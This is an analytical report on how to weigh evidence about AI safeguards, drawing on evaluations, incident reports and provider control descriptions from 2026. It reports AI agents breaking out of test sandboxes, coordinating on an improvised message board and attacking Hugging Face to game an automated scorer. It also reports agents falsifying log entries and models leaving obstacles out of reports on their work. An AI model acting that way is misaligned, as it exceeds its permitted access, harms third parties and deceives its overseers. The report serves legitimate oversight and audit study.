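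The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately removed some of OpenAI's standard safeguards, which are meant to block this behaviour, so the 29.2 per cent figure doesn't show how often the behaviour happens in the product customers use. UK AISI said that the conditions of another cyber test with the same setting don't reflect what the public gets. The scenario behind the 29.2 per cent figure was also unusual, since few customers give an agent an offensive hacking task and a record of failed attempts.

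The test shows that Astra's own training can't be relied on to prevent an attack of this kind if the classifiers miss it. To learn how well the whole product would prevent such attacks, testers would have to repeat the simulation with the classifiers on, in the configuration that OpenAI sells. The existing result applies more directly to users with special access. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI invited security professionals to apply for models with fewer safeguards, and a similar version of Astra would be closer to the one UK AISI tested.

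OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's alignment evaluations found the model less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This sounds quite different from UK AISI's result, but both could be true, since a model can behave better on average and much worse in one demanding situation. On 9 September, almost three weeks before UK AISI published its result, OpenAI added a warning to Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

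### How much weight to give good and bad conduct

People often argue that good conduct in tests is weak evidence, because a badly behaved model that recognises a test will behave well until it ends. The usual reply is that misconduct in tests is then strong evidence, because a model that misbehaves when it may be observed is unlikely to behave better when unobserved. Both claims can be checked with the kind of calculation Kaur applies to red teams.

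Suppose an agent is either trustworthy or untrustworthy. A trustworthy agent passes a certain test 95 per cent of the time and fails the rest through honest misunderstanding. An untrustworthy one passes 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't recognise the test. If it recognises the test four times in five and always behaves well when it does, it passes 82 per cent of the time overall. The table shows how far one result would shift the odds that the agent is trustworthy. In the last row, the scenario is so contrived that a trustworthy agent fails it 15 per cent of the time.

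| Situation (invented figures) | A pass multiplies the odds of "trustworthy" by | A failure multiplies the odds of "untrustworthy" by |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never recognises the test | 9.5 | 18 |
| An untrustworthy agent recognises it four times in five | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| The same, with a contrived scenario | 1.04 | 1.2 |

As the argument claims, a pass on these tests provides almost no evidence of trustworthiness when a model can recognize that it is being tested. A failure is more informative, but it is strong evidence that a model is untrustworthy only if a trustworthy one would rarely fail the same test. How strong the evidence is therefore depends on how well the tester has ruled out innocent explanations for the failure.

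One such explanation is that the scenario left the model little choice. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Lynch, a researcher on an Anthropic study in which models resorted to blackmail. He says the researchers closed off alternatives until the harmful action was the best one available, but points out that the model could always have accepted being replaced. That defence seems sound if the claim is only that the model can resort to blackmail under pressure. It is little help in estimating how often an ordinary user would encounter anything similar.

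Unclear instructions are another possible explanation. OpenAI notes that in an earlier UK AISI cyber test that led to unauthorised actions, nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could use the open internet. UK AISI's rewritten instructions for Astra are valuable because they removed much of that ambiguity and the attacks still didn't stop completely.

The remaining explanation for Astra is that it may have known the environment was a simulation. According to Help Net Security, UK AISI considers this the main limitation of its results. A model that knows it is in a simulation might behave worse because attacking imaginary software hurts nobody, in which case the 29.2 per cent would overstate the danger. But this is reassuring only if the model can reliably tell a simulation from reality, and agents have already attacked real organisations' systems during tests. From those incidents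 and its reading of the transcripts, UK AISI cautiously concludes that it is "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation, and the evidence supports that conclusion.

The evidence on whether GPT-5.6 Sol engages in sabotage is weaker but still useful. UK AISI treats it as initial evidence against a strong tendency towards explicit, targeted sabotage, and qualifies even that because of evaluation awareness and the small range of scenarios. The test would probably have exposed a model that sabotaged crudely and habitually, but it is much less informative about one that would do so only rarely, or only when confident that nobody was checking.

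### The model that OpenAI didn't release

Misconduct in a test can justify delaying a model's release even when nobody knows how often it would occur in use. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which follows a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September, reports that in internal tests the model sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication of its actions.

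Jain also said that the model had improved by becoming less inclined to give up when a task got hard. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour, and it had already blamed persistence for some of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. If greater persistence does make unauthorised behaviour more likely, a developer can't make the agent more useful first and fix its conduct afterwards.

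Shelving a flagship model is expensive, so the decision is much better evidence that OpenAI takes its conduct tests seriously than any statement in a system card. But the tests may not have been the only reason. Three days before the report, OpenAI had disclosed that a different model had got around its internet restrictions during training, and the company was under pressure to show restraint. As with its misuse safeguards, OpenAI hasn't published the standard that a model's conduct has to meet.

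OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Thezvi argues that, given this greater awareness, similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. This fits the formula above, in which the possible rate of misconduct outside recognised tests goes up if *r* stays the same while *w* rises. GPT-6.2 Astra was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. Communication was one of the areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back, had fallen short, and a comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra does any better than GPT-6.1 Astra.

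## Incident reports

UK AISI was so cautious about GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks because a simulation can't establish what a model would do outside it. An incident report can establish that for one event. If AI agents have broken into a company that had nothing to do with their test, there is no need to argue about whether the test was realistic. An incident can also reveal a danger that testers hadn't considered. OpenAI describes the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Few testers would have thought to check whether hundreds of agents that were meant to work alone might organise an attack.

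Incident reports lack much of what makes a test informative. A tester knows how many attacks succeeded and how many failed. An incident report usually describes one successful attack and gives no count of the attempts that the safeguards stopped or the failures that nobody noticed. The organisation whose safeguard failed often writes the report, and it knows more about the event than anyone else but also has more reason to play it down.

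### How two companies identified the attacker

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for researchers and other companies. On 16 July, it announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that somebody had broken into part of its production systems over the previous weekend. The company's own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, had caught the intrusion. Hugging Face concluded from a log of more than 17,000 events that AI agents had run the attack from start to finish. It didn't know which model they used, but suggested it was either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one.

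Both guesses were wrong. The victim's records could show that an attack had happened and roughly what it had reached, but not whose safeguards had failed. They did contain some evidence about a different safeguard, the filters on commercial models. When Hugging Face's staff asked these models to help analyse the attack logs, the filters blocked the requests, and the staff had to use an open-weight model instead. System cards report false positives on prepared questions, which were probably not written with a company under attack in mind.

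OpenAI got its first relevant alert on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by agents on OpenAI's own research systems. That activity played no part in the earlier attack on Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face to have them revoked. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them in response to its own incident, and had also found one of OpenAI's hostnames during its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail is that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it tried to warn the victim. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

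The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which a model must exploit a known weakness in software. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers for this capability test. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack is therefore not evidence that a customer could get past the safeguards on ChatGPT. The defences that failed were the sandbox, the restrictions on internet access and the people watching both.

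Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises what OpenAI disclosed in August about the last and most instructive of these failures. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, but the people on call said the test didn't need to stop. A second alert, on 5 July, led OpenAI to discover that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, added restrictions and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and four days later agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

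A test of OpenAI's monitoring would have counted both alerts as successes because the tool detected real misconduct each time. Nobody measures how often on-call engineers dismiss an odd hacking-test result that matters.

### Three accounts of the same attack

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a joint report the same day. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the agents did and why. Hugging Face had by then released a longer account of its own. Schneier (2026) quotes it in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

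| Author | Main evidence | Who set the limits | What the agents wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 17,600 recovered actions, 9 to 13 July | Hugging Face | To steal the test's solutions |
| OpenAI | Its own systems, the agents' reasoning and past training runs | OpenAI | To find or steal the solutions |
| METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 agent transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI | Mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked |

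The disagreement in the last column affects how to prevent such incidents. If the agents were looking for solutions, a company could remove the incentive by keeping solutions off the internet. If they were trying to fool the scorer, that wouldn't help, and the same thing could happen wherever a program grades an agent's work.

METR and Redwood's interpretation looks better supported. Hugging Face reconstructed the agents' actions from logs, and actions alone are weak evidence of motive. Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another. They found that within hours of setting up their message board, the agents could already produce the answer that each task required. The agents didn't submit it because they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. Stealing a list of answers would have done little to solve that problem. (OpenAI's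 version of the test actually had no such check.) OpenAI could also read the agents' reasoning and still wrote of stealing solutions, though it may have been simplifying.

The accounts also differ on whether the agents falsified their records. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification, all of it small in scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, and think they probably missed some. OpenAI may have meant only that agents never altered a log after it was written, and Wijk and colleagues found no cases of that either. But false entries still make a transcript less reliable, and investigators of future incidents will have to work from records like these.

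OpenAI attributes the attack to "an outlier scenario" that combined very persistent models, impossible tasks and messages from other agents. The figures on impossible tasks support part of this explanation. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so a task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

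An attack on this scale may well have needed rare conditions, but "outlier" is harder to accept as a description of the behaviour behind it, which was not rare by July. OpenAI found in its own review that agents had been improvising message boards in training since May, and that probing of off-limits systems had increased during one of the training runs behind the main model. In some cases, training had rewarded it. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot".

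OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its products would have caught the attack. In preliminary experiments, its production instructions and software cut the models' tendency to compromise off-limits systems in ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100, and an automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Wijk and colleagues think the cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions, but they didn't test this. OpenAI's claim matters a great deal to customers, but the evidence for it comes from experiments that OpenAI designed after the attack and ran on its own systems.

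### How independent the outside investigation was

The outside investigators didn't test the claim because their agreement with OpenAI excluded it. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the missed warnings in May and the agents' further attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they hid their actions or worked together. The questions didn't cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, what role training played or how well OpenAI responded.

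The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine researchers. They took no fee but accepted about $400,000 in free model use for their analysis. They couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

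The investigators' access improved when they complained about it. Their first 285 or so transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, which left out most of the agents that didn't join in, so the sample couldn't show what share did. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had come into contact with the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Very few incident reports estimate how much the investigators missed.

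Three people couldn't read over a thousand transcripts that often ran to millions of words or word fragments each, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. This was awkward because about 5 per cent of the attacking agents had run on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it didn't make clear that an action had been malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no case of it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed one.

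A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken the credit for an independent investigation. The criticism is fair regarding the questions the investigation left out, but on those it covered, it produced findings that differ from OpenAI's, which is some evidence that the authors reached their own conclusions.

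### From event to publication

Other incidents in 2026 took very different lengths of time to come out.

| Incident | Earliest event | Disclosure | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July, by the victim | 5 days |
| UK AISI's cyber test | 25 July | 4 August, by UK AISI | 10 days |
| Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September, when the government learned of it | 84 days |
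| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | April | 30 July, by Anthropic | 3 to 4 months |
| Google's test | May | September, when Google confirmed it | 3 to 5 months |

Each interval includes both the time somebody took to notice the incident and the time they then took to report it. An 84-day interval could mean that an organisation's monitoring was poor, if it noticed nothing for twelve weeks and then reported at once, or that its disclosure was poor, if it noticed on the first day and kept quiet.

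According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in one of the institute's own cyber tests took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the actions began, and contained the incident within about an hour. Cyber Daily dates the institute's post to 4 August, seven days after the team noticed the problem.

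It had found the problem itself, but partly by luck. The alert came from general security monitoring, which happened to detect how one agent was hiding its traffic. Nothing was monitoring the test itself as it ran. An agent that had used an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

The dates also show that prompt disclosure protects people only if others act on it. UK AISI's agents started misbehaving nine days after Hugging Face's announcement and four days after OpenAI's. The institute had deliberately given them open internet access and concedes it didn't reconsider that choice quickly enough as models became more capable.

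Early reports are better at establishing that something happened than at explaining it. UK AISI wrote in its first post that it couldn't yet be certain when the agent had understood that its actions were real. AISI lists two follow-ups, one on 1 October about changes to its security and one on 23 October, 87 days after the alert, about why Claude Mythos 5, the Anthropic model behind most of the actions, had pursued the attack. In the Hugging Face case, Fortune (2026) was still separating what was known from what wasn't in late July, and OpenAI's missed alerts didn't become public until the end of August.

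### Attempts and undetected failures

UK AISI also published the number of attempts, which is rare in incident reports. It had run the same challenge 122 times with seven models, and agents took unauthorised actions in ten of those runs. Nine were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the rates would be about 11 to 35 per cent for Mythos 5 and 0.5 to 15 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

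The nine runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them, so some of the runs resulted from others. In some runs, the task instructions were also faulty and led agents to believe that they couldn't succeed within the rules. The intervals are therefore too narrow even for this one challenge, and they don't apply to a customer's agent with a different job.

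Counting failures is even harder for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and 700 joined the attack. This could count as 700 failures or as one failure that spread. A rate per agent would mean little, because most of the 700 might have behaved well if they had never found the board.

A count of undetected failures is impossible by definition, but it is possible to work out how many there could be. Suppose that failures occur independently, that we would expect λ of them in a year, and that each has one chance in five of being detected and published. The chance that the public record shows no incidents at all is

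P(no published incidents) = e^(−λ/5)

The chance of an empty record falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 15, so at the usual 5 per cent level, an empty record is compatible with a system that fails about 15 times a year. (For a fixed number of failures, the limit is slightly lower, at 13, because 0.8¹³ is 5.5 per cent and 0.8¹⁴ is 4.4 per cent.) If only one failure in fifty reached the public, the figure would rise to about 150. The one-in-five rate is invented. Nobody knows the true rate, and without some idea of it, the absence of incidents is hardly evidence that safeguards work.

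Companies can learn more about their own detection rate by searching old records. Anthropic did this after finding that its models had reached real systems in four incidents, the three it disclosed in July and a later one. All four happened in cybersecurity tests from the same outside partner. A configuration error had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions said they had no access. Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

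This is much better than an empty record, because the search had known cases to find, but there were only four. If a search misses a share *m* of such incidents, it will find all four with a probability of (1 − *m*)⁴, which stays above 5 per cent until *m* reaches about 53 per cent. Finding all four is thus compatible with a search that misses half of such incidents. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search, so an unfamiliar kind of incident would probably be easier to miss. Anthropic could get a tighter estimate by planting a few dozen invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts.

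Another approach is to compare two independent lists of incidents. Suppose a company's monitoring finds eight incidents in a year and outsiders report five, four of which the company had already found. The monitoring caught four-fifths of the outsiders' cases. If it caught the same share of all incidents, its eight are four-fifths of a total of about ten. The two lists contain nine different incidents, so about one went undetected. This estimate is probably too low, because the best-hidden incidents are likely to be hard for both sides to find.

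### Reports on malicious users

Developers also publish reports on people who have tried to misuse their models, often as threat intelligence. In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in September and banned the accounts.

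A banned account proves that the developer detected something, but also that it had failed to keep the person from getting an account. How serious that failure was depends on what happened before the ban. If the model refused every harmful request and the refusals led to the ban, the safeguards mostly worked as intended. The failure was more serious with GTG-1002, because Claude had already helped the group break into real organisations by the time Anthropic stopped it. A useful report on a malicious user would therefore include how long the account was active, what help the model gave, and whether a classifier, an employee or a victim first detected the misuse.

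The number of bans is even harder to interpret than the number of incidents. If a company bans 100 accounts in one quarter and 200 in the next, misuse may have doubled or the company may have become twice as good at spotting it. One person may also run several of the accounts. Malicious users who were never caught can't appear in these reports, so the published cases probably overrepresent clumsy attackers. The GTG-1002 case shows that some capable attackers are caught too, but we can't tell from it what share of them are.

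### Whether candour makes a company look worse

If a company's safeguards look bad because it published its failures, it has a reason to publish fewer. In an invented example, one company has five failures in a year and publishes four of them. Its competitor has 20 failures, notices few of them, and publishes one. Someone who counts reports will conclude that the second company is four times as safe, even though it had four times as many failures.

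The incentive also affects independent authors. Wijk and colleagues write that they were aware of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers should assume that the same consideration influences other authors who don't mention it.

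Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered instead whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the new models' power. A frightening story may well help to sell a model, but this explanation fits the facts badly. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents were involved, and UK AISI has no model to sell. OpenAI also stopped all work on the research model behind most of the attack.

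A company deserves more credit for candour when it discloses something it could have kept quiet. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July was prompt, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public and had one of OpenAI's hostnames in its records, so OpenAI might not have been able to hide its involvement for long. Outsiders would have had far more trouble discovering that OpenAI's staff had investigated an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, or that its training had sometimes rewarded the behaviour. Those admissions are better evidence of candour, but a company is also most likely to leave out such details if it expects the public to punish it for every failure.

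The LessWrong commenter's remedy was to require developers by law to admit investigators once an incident is serious enough, and to give them the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should also trace misconduct back to the training that caused it and check whether the developer's fixes would work. METR expects this to take weeks or months, compared with the six days its staff had at OpenAI.

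A duty to report incidents would make the published numbers easier to compare, but only for failures that companies notice. A duty limited to those failures could make matters worse, because a company that monitored its agents less would have less to report. To avoid rewarding weak monitoring, the law would also have to set a minimum standard for monitoring, and somebody would have to check that companies met it.

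## Providers' descriptions of their controls, and audits of them

Auditors routinely check whether companies meet a standard, and they usually start from what the company has written about itself. AI providers publish safety frameworks, usage policies (what customers may not do with a model), retention policies (how long the company keeps conversations) and the terms of trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. Their security statements describe, among other things, how they protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the provider's classifiers or account bans. A few providers also list what their classifiers are supposed to block.

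These documents contain few test results, but they describe things outside testers cannot examine, such as what happens to a conversation after it ends.

### Design and operation

Auditors distinguish between a control that is suitably designed and one that has operated effectively. A suitably designed control would achieve its purpose if carried out as described. To show that it has operated effectively, the auditor needs evidence that people and machines carried it out as described over some period.

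SOC 2 reports, which accountants write about companies that handle other people's data, come in two types. In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company has described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably, as of one date. A Type II report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures found.

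Suppose a provider states that employees need a manager's approval to read a customer's conversations. For a Type I report, the auditor might read the rule and follow one request through the approval system. For Type II, the auditor would take a sample of the year's accesses and look for the approval behind each. If all 25 accesses in a random sample had one, the calculation used for FAR.AI's failed attacks gives the highest failure rate compatible with that result:

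(1 − *p*)²⁵ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.11

About one in nine accesses could still have lacked approval. The sample is large enough to detect a company routinely ignoring its own rule, but it would probably miss an employee who broke it once.

Classifiers don't fit this scheme well. If a company also controls changes to its software, auditors often test an automated control only once or a few times, because a program that rejects a wrong password today will reject it tomorrow. But a classifier's decision depends on the wording of each message, and attackers choose their wording to get past it. An auditor could confirm that a classifier had run on every message for a year without learning whether it would stop a determined attacker.

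A SOC 2 report also covers only the systems and criteria the company selects, and the criteria typically concern security and confidentiality. A provider can therefore have an excellent Type II report that doesn't cover biological misuse. The provider normally shares the full report with customers and prospective customers under confidentiality terms, and everyone else learns only that it exists.

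### What a customer can check

Anthropic has described the controls on Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, in unusual detail. If a classifier blocks a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead, and Anthropic notifies the user. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), an analysis for corporate customers, gives Anthropic's estimate that this happens in under 5 per cent of sessions. Any customer can confirm that the notice exists by sending a request that triggers it, but other controls are much harder to observe.

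| What a provider describes | What an outsider can check | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked requests go to a weaker model, with a notice | The notice, for any request they send | How many requests the classifier wrongly let through |
| A list of what the classifiers block | Whether the harmless uses on the list get through | The threshold for blocking, and changes to it |
| Deletion of conversations after 30 days | The wording of the contract | Whether every copy is gone, and who read it first |
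| Monitoring for misuse | A suspended account, after the fact | The share of traffic covered, and how fast staff react |
| Trusted access for vetted users | Their own application | How carefully the provider vets everyone else |
| Protection of model weights | Nothing, unless a theft becomes public | Almost everything |

The exact wording matters in Anthropic's list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers block, which sorts requests into four categories. Anthropic aims to block all prohibited uses, such as ransomware. It expects to block high-risk dual-use work, such as breaking into a client's systems to test them, until it can better limit access to trustworthy users. It expects to allow many low-risk dual-use requests but still blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin. The fourth category is benign work, such as analysing security logs.

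If the classifiers block a customer's log analysis, that is an error by Anthropic's own definition. A blocked request in the low-risk category doesn't show whether the classifiers are working correctly, because Anthropic has said it will block some of these requests and allow others. For prohibited uses, the company describes what it *intends* the classifiers to block, so a jailbreak would show that the control had failed, but not that the description was false.

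One of the boundaries can move while the text stays the same. Anthropic tries to keep Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. When a competitor releases a better model that can find some of them, Anthropic is more willing to let Fable 5 find those too.

It is nearly impossible for customers to verify a provider's description of how long it keeps their data. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks and find ways to stop them. According to Forrester, Anthropic says that it logs all human access to the data and deletes the data after 30 days "in almost all cases". A customer can't find out by prompting the model whether a conversation from 40 days ago still exists. An auditor with access to the company's storage could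 search its databases and backups for a few dozen old conversations.

Monitoring is similar, but in one case outsiders were able to test it. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misconduct. METR reported in October 2026 that the two had found several new vulnerabilities.

Forrester points out that customers depend on Fable 5's safeguards without operating them, and advises companies to add their own controls for anything they need to detect or prevent. A customer may not know that it depends on Fable 5's safeguards, since any of its software suppliers could switch to Fable 5 overnight.

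### The restriction that users couldn't see

Fable 5 launched with another restriction that gave users no notice. If Anthropic's systems detected a request related to cutting-edge AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models, they would make the model less effective. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. After a day of angry criticism from researchers and developers, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the restriction visible.

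The critics objected to the secrecy, but Anthropic had published the description of the safeguard. Without that description, hardly anyone could have found out about it, because language models give weak answers for many reasons and a user who got one would have had little cause to suspect a safeguard.

Systematic testing would have been difficult too, whereas a single blocked request is enough to reveal the visible fallback. If the restriction lowered the model's success rate on some set of programming tasks from 80 to 70 per cent, a tester would need about 290 tasks with the restriction and 290 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The tester would also need an unrestricted copy of the model, which ordinary customers didn't have.

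Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect roughly 0.03 per cent of traffic. At that rate, someone would have to examine about 10,000 randomly chosen requests to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one that was affected. The figure is reassuring for a typical customer but nearly meaningless for someone who trains models for a living, who might have encountered the restriction every day. The restriction could also have led outside researchers who tested Fable 5 through the public product to underestimate its ability to do AI research.

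It is reasonable to keep safeguards invisible, because attackers can learn from a visible block where the boundary is, and each refusal helps them find a way around it. Anthropic defended the original policy by saying it would avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms. But secrecy also keeps honest users from noticing errors and outsiders from confirming that the control works as described.

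The reversal is only partly verifiable. A notice now shows that the restriction has acted on a request, but the absence of a notice doesn't rule out another restriction that Anthropic has kept hidden.

### Commitments that change

Anthropic changed that restriction within about a day of the launch. Other descriptions can also become outdated. The company says its list of blocked cyber uses reflects "current intended behavior" and might change. The 30-day retention rule overrode agreements that some business customers had negotiated for Anthropic to keep none of their data. According to Forrester, those customers couldn't use the new models without accepting the rule.

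The most important change of this kind in 2026 was to Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

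The old pledge was arguably unwise, because a pause by one developer achieves little if less careful competitors carry on. But changing it makes the framework harder to use as evidence. An auditor who checked Anthropic's compliance in January and again in March would have applied different criteria, and the company could have passed both times. A claim that a developer complies with its framework therefore needs to include a version number and a date.

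Outsiders can easily find changes to a published framework by comparing the two versions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks, and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with them. These rules give a framework more weight than an ordinary company blog post, although the law still lets developers lower their own standards.

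Version 3.0 also relies on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is acceptable. Outsiders have reviewed some of these reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the February 2026 report and draws on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers tried to mark each place where their conclusions depended on non-public evidence. In October and November, METR published reviews of two sections of the August report. Reviewers who work from documents and answers can find gaps in an argument, but they can't easily tell whether staff carried out a control every day.

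### A control that works as described and misses its aim

Even evidence that a control has operated perfectly wouldn't show that it reduces harm. For example, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, proposes tiers of access based on how dangerous a tool is and who wants to use it. The tiers should make misuse less likely and give somebody a basis for overseeing how people use the tools. Both benefits disappear if an unapproved user can build a copy, since nobody would check the copy's users or record what they did with it.

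In *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), UK AISI and SecureBio tested how easily AI coding agents could build such copies. They gave four agents the training data for three published tools, 12 hours on one graphics processor and no internet access. Each agent received either the abstract or the full text of the scientific paper describing the tool, and made three attempts in each condition. The researchers scored each copy as a percentage of the original's result on one measure.

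| Tool | Average score with the abstract only | Average score with the full paper | Average cost of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-source molecular design tool | 101–102% | 99–101% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN (designs protein sequences) | 68–101% | 77–110% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3 (generates protein structures) | 0–20% | 0–23% | $31.24 |

The ranges run from the weakest agent to the strongest. The last row excludes GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored about 100 per cent by returning known protein structures from a lookup table. Muthupandiyan and colleagues count that as a failure to do the task and conclude that no agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3.

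Withholding the full paper lowered the four agents' average score for ProteinMPNN only from 92.2 to 84.5 per cent, and it had no useful effect for the closed-source tool. The owner of such a tool could keep the code secret, vet every user and pass a year-long audit of the vetting, and someone with the training data could still match the tool on this measure for about $13.

AISI presents the study as a test of managed access. It weakens the case for relying on secret code but is less conclusive about dangerous tools. Two of the three tools are open source, so nobody needs to rebuild them, and the agents may have remembered parts of the published code. The researchers found moderate evidence of this for ProteinMPNN. For the closed-source tool, they measured how often it produced valid molecules. Scores on this measure are close to the maximum for everyone, and they don't show whether the molecules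 would do anything in a living body. The researchers also supplied the training data, which a real imitator would have to find. Access to that data may be the barrier most worth protecting, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues recommend more work on controlling access to data.

The researchers had wanted to include Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task. So Anthropic's safeguards did operate, but they couldn't protect the tools because other agents, including the open-weight model Kimi K3, didn't refuse. An auditor judging whether an access control is suitably designed should therefore ask how else an excluded user could get the same result, as Clymer and colleagues do in their safety case, which has to rule out other routes to harm.

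### Who can demand evidence

Outsiders can't search a provider's backups or watch its staff vet applicants, so a provider's description of its controls becomes evidence only if someone with the power or permission to inspect them checks it. The European Commission has the broadest legal powers to do this. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a provider. If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and require access that may include source code. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

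The Commission would see the results of such an evaluation, but confidentiality rules protect trade secrets, so the public might learn only that the Commission had imposed a fine or required a change. Customers would benefit if the provider fixed a weak control, but they might never find out how weak it had been.

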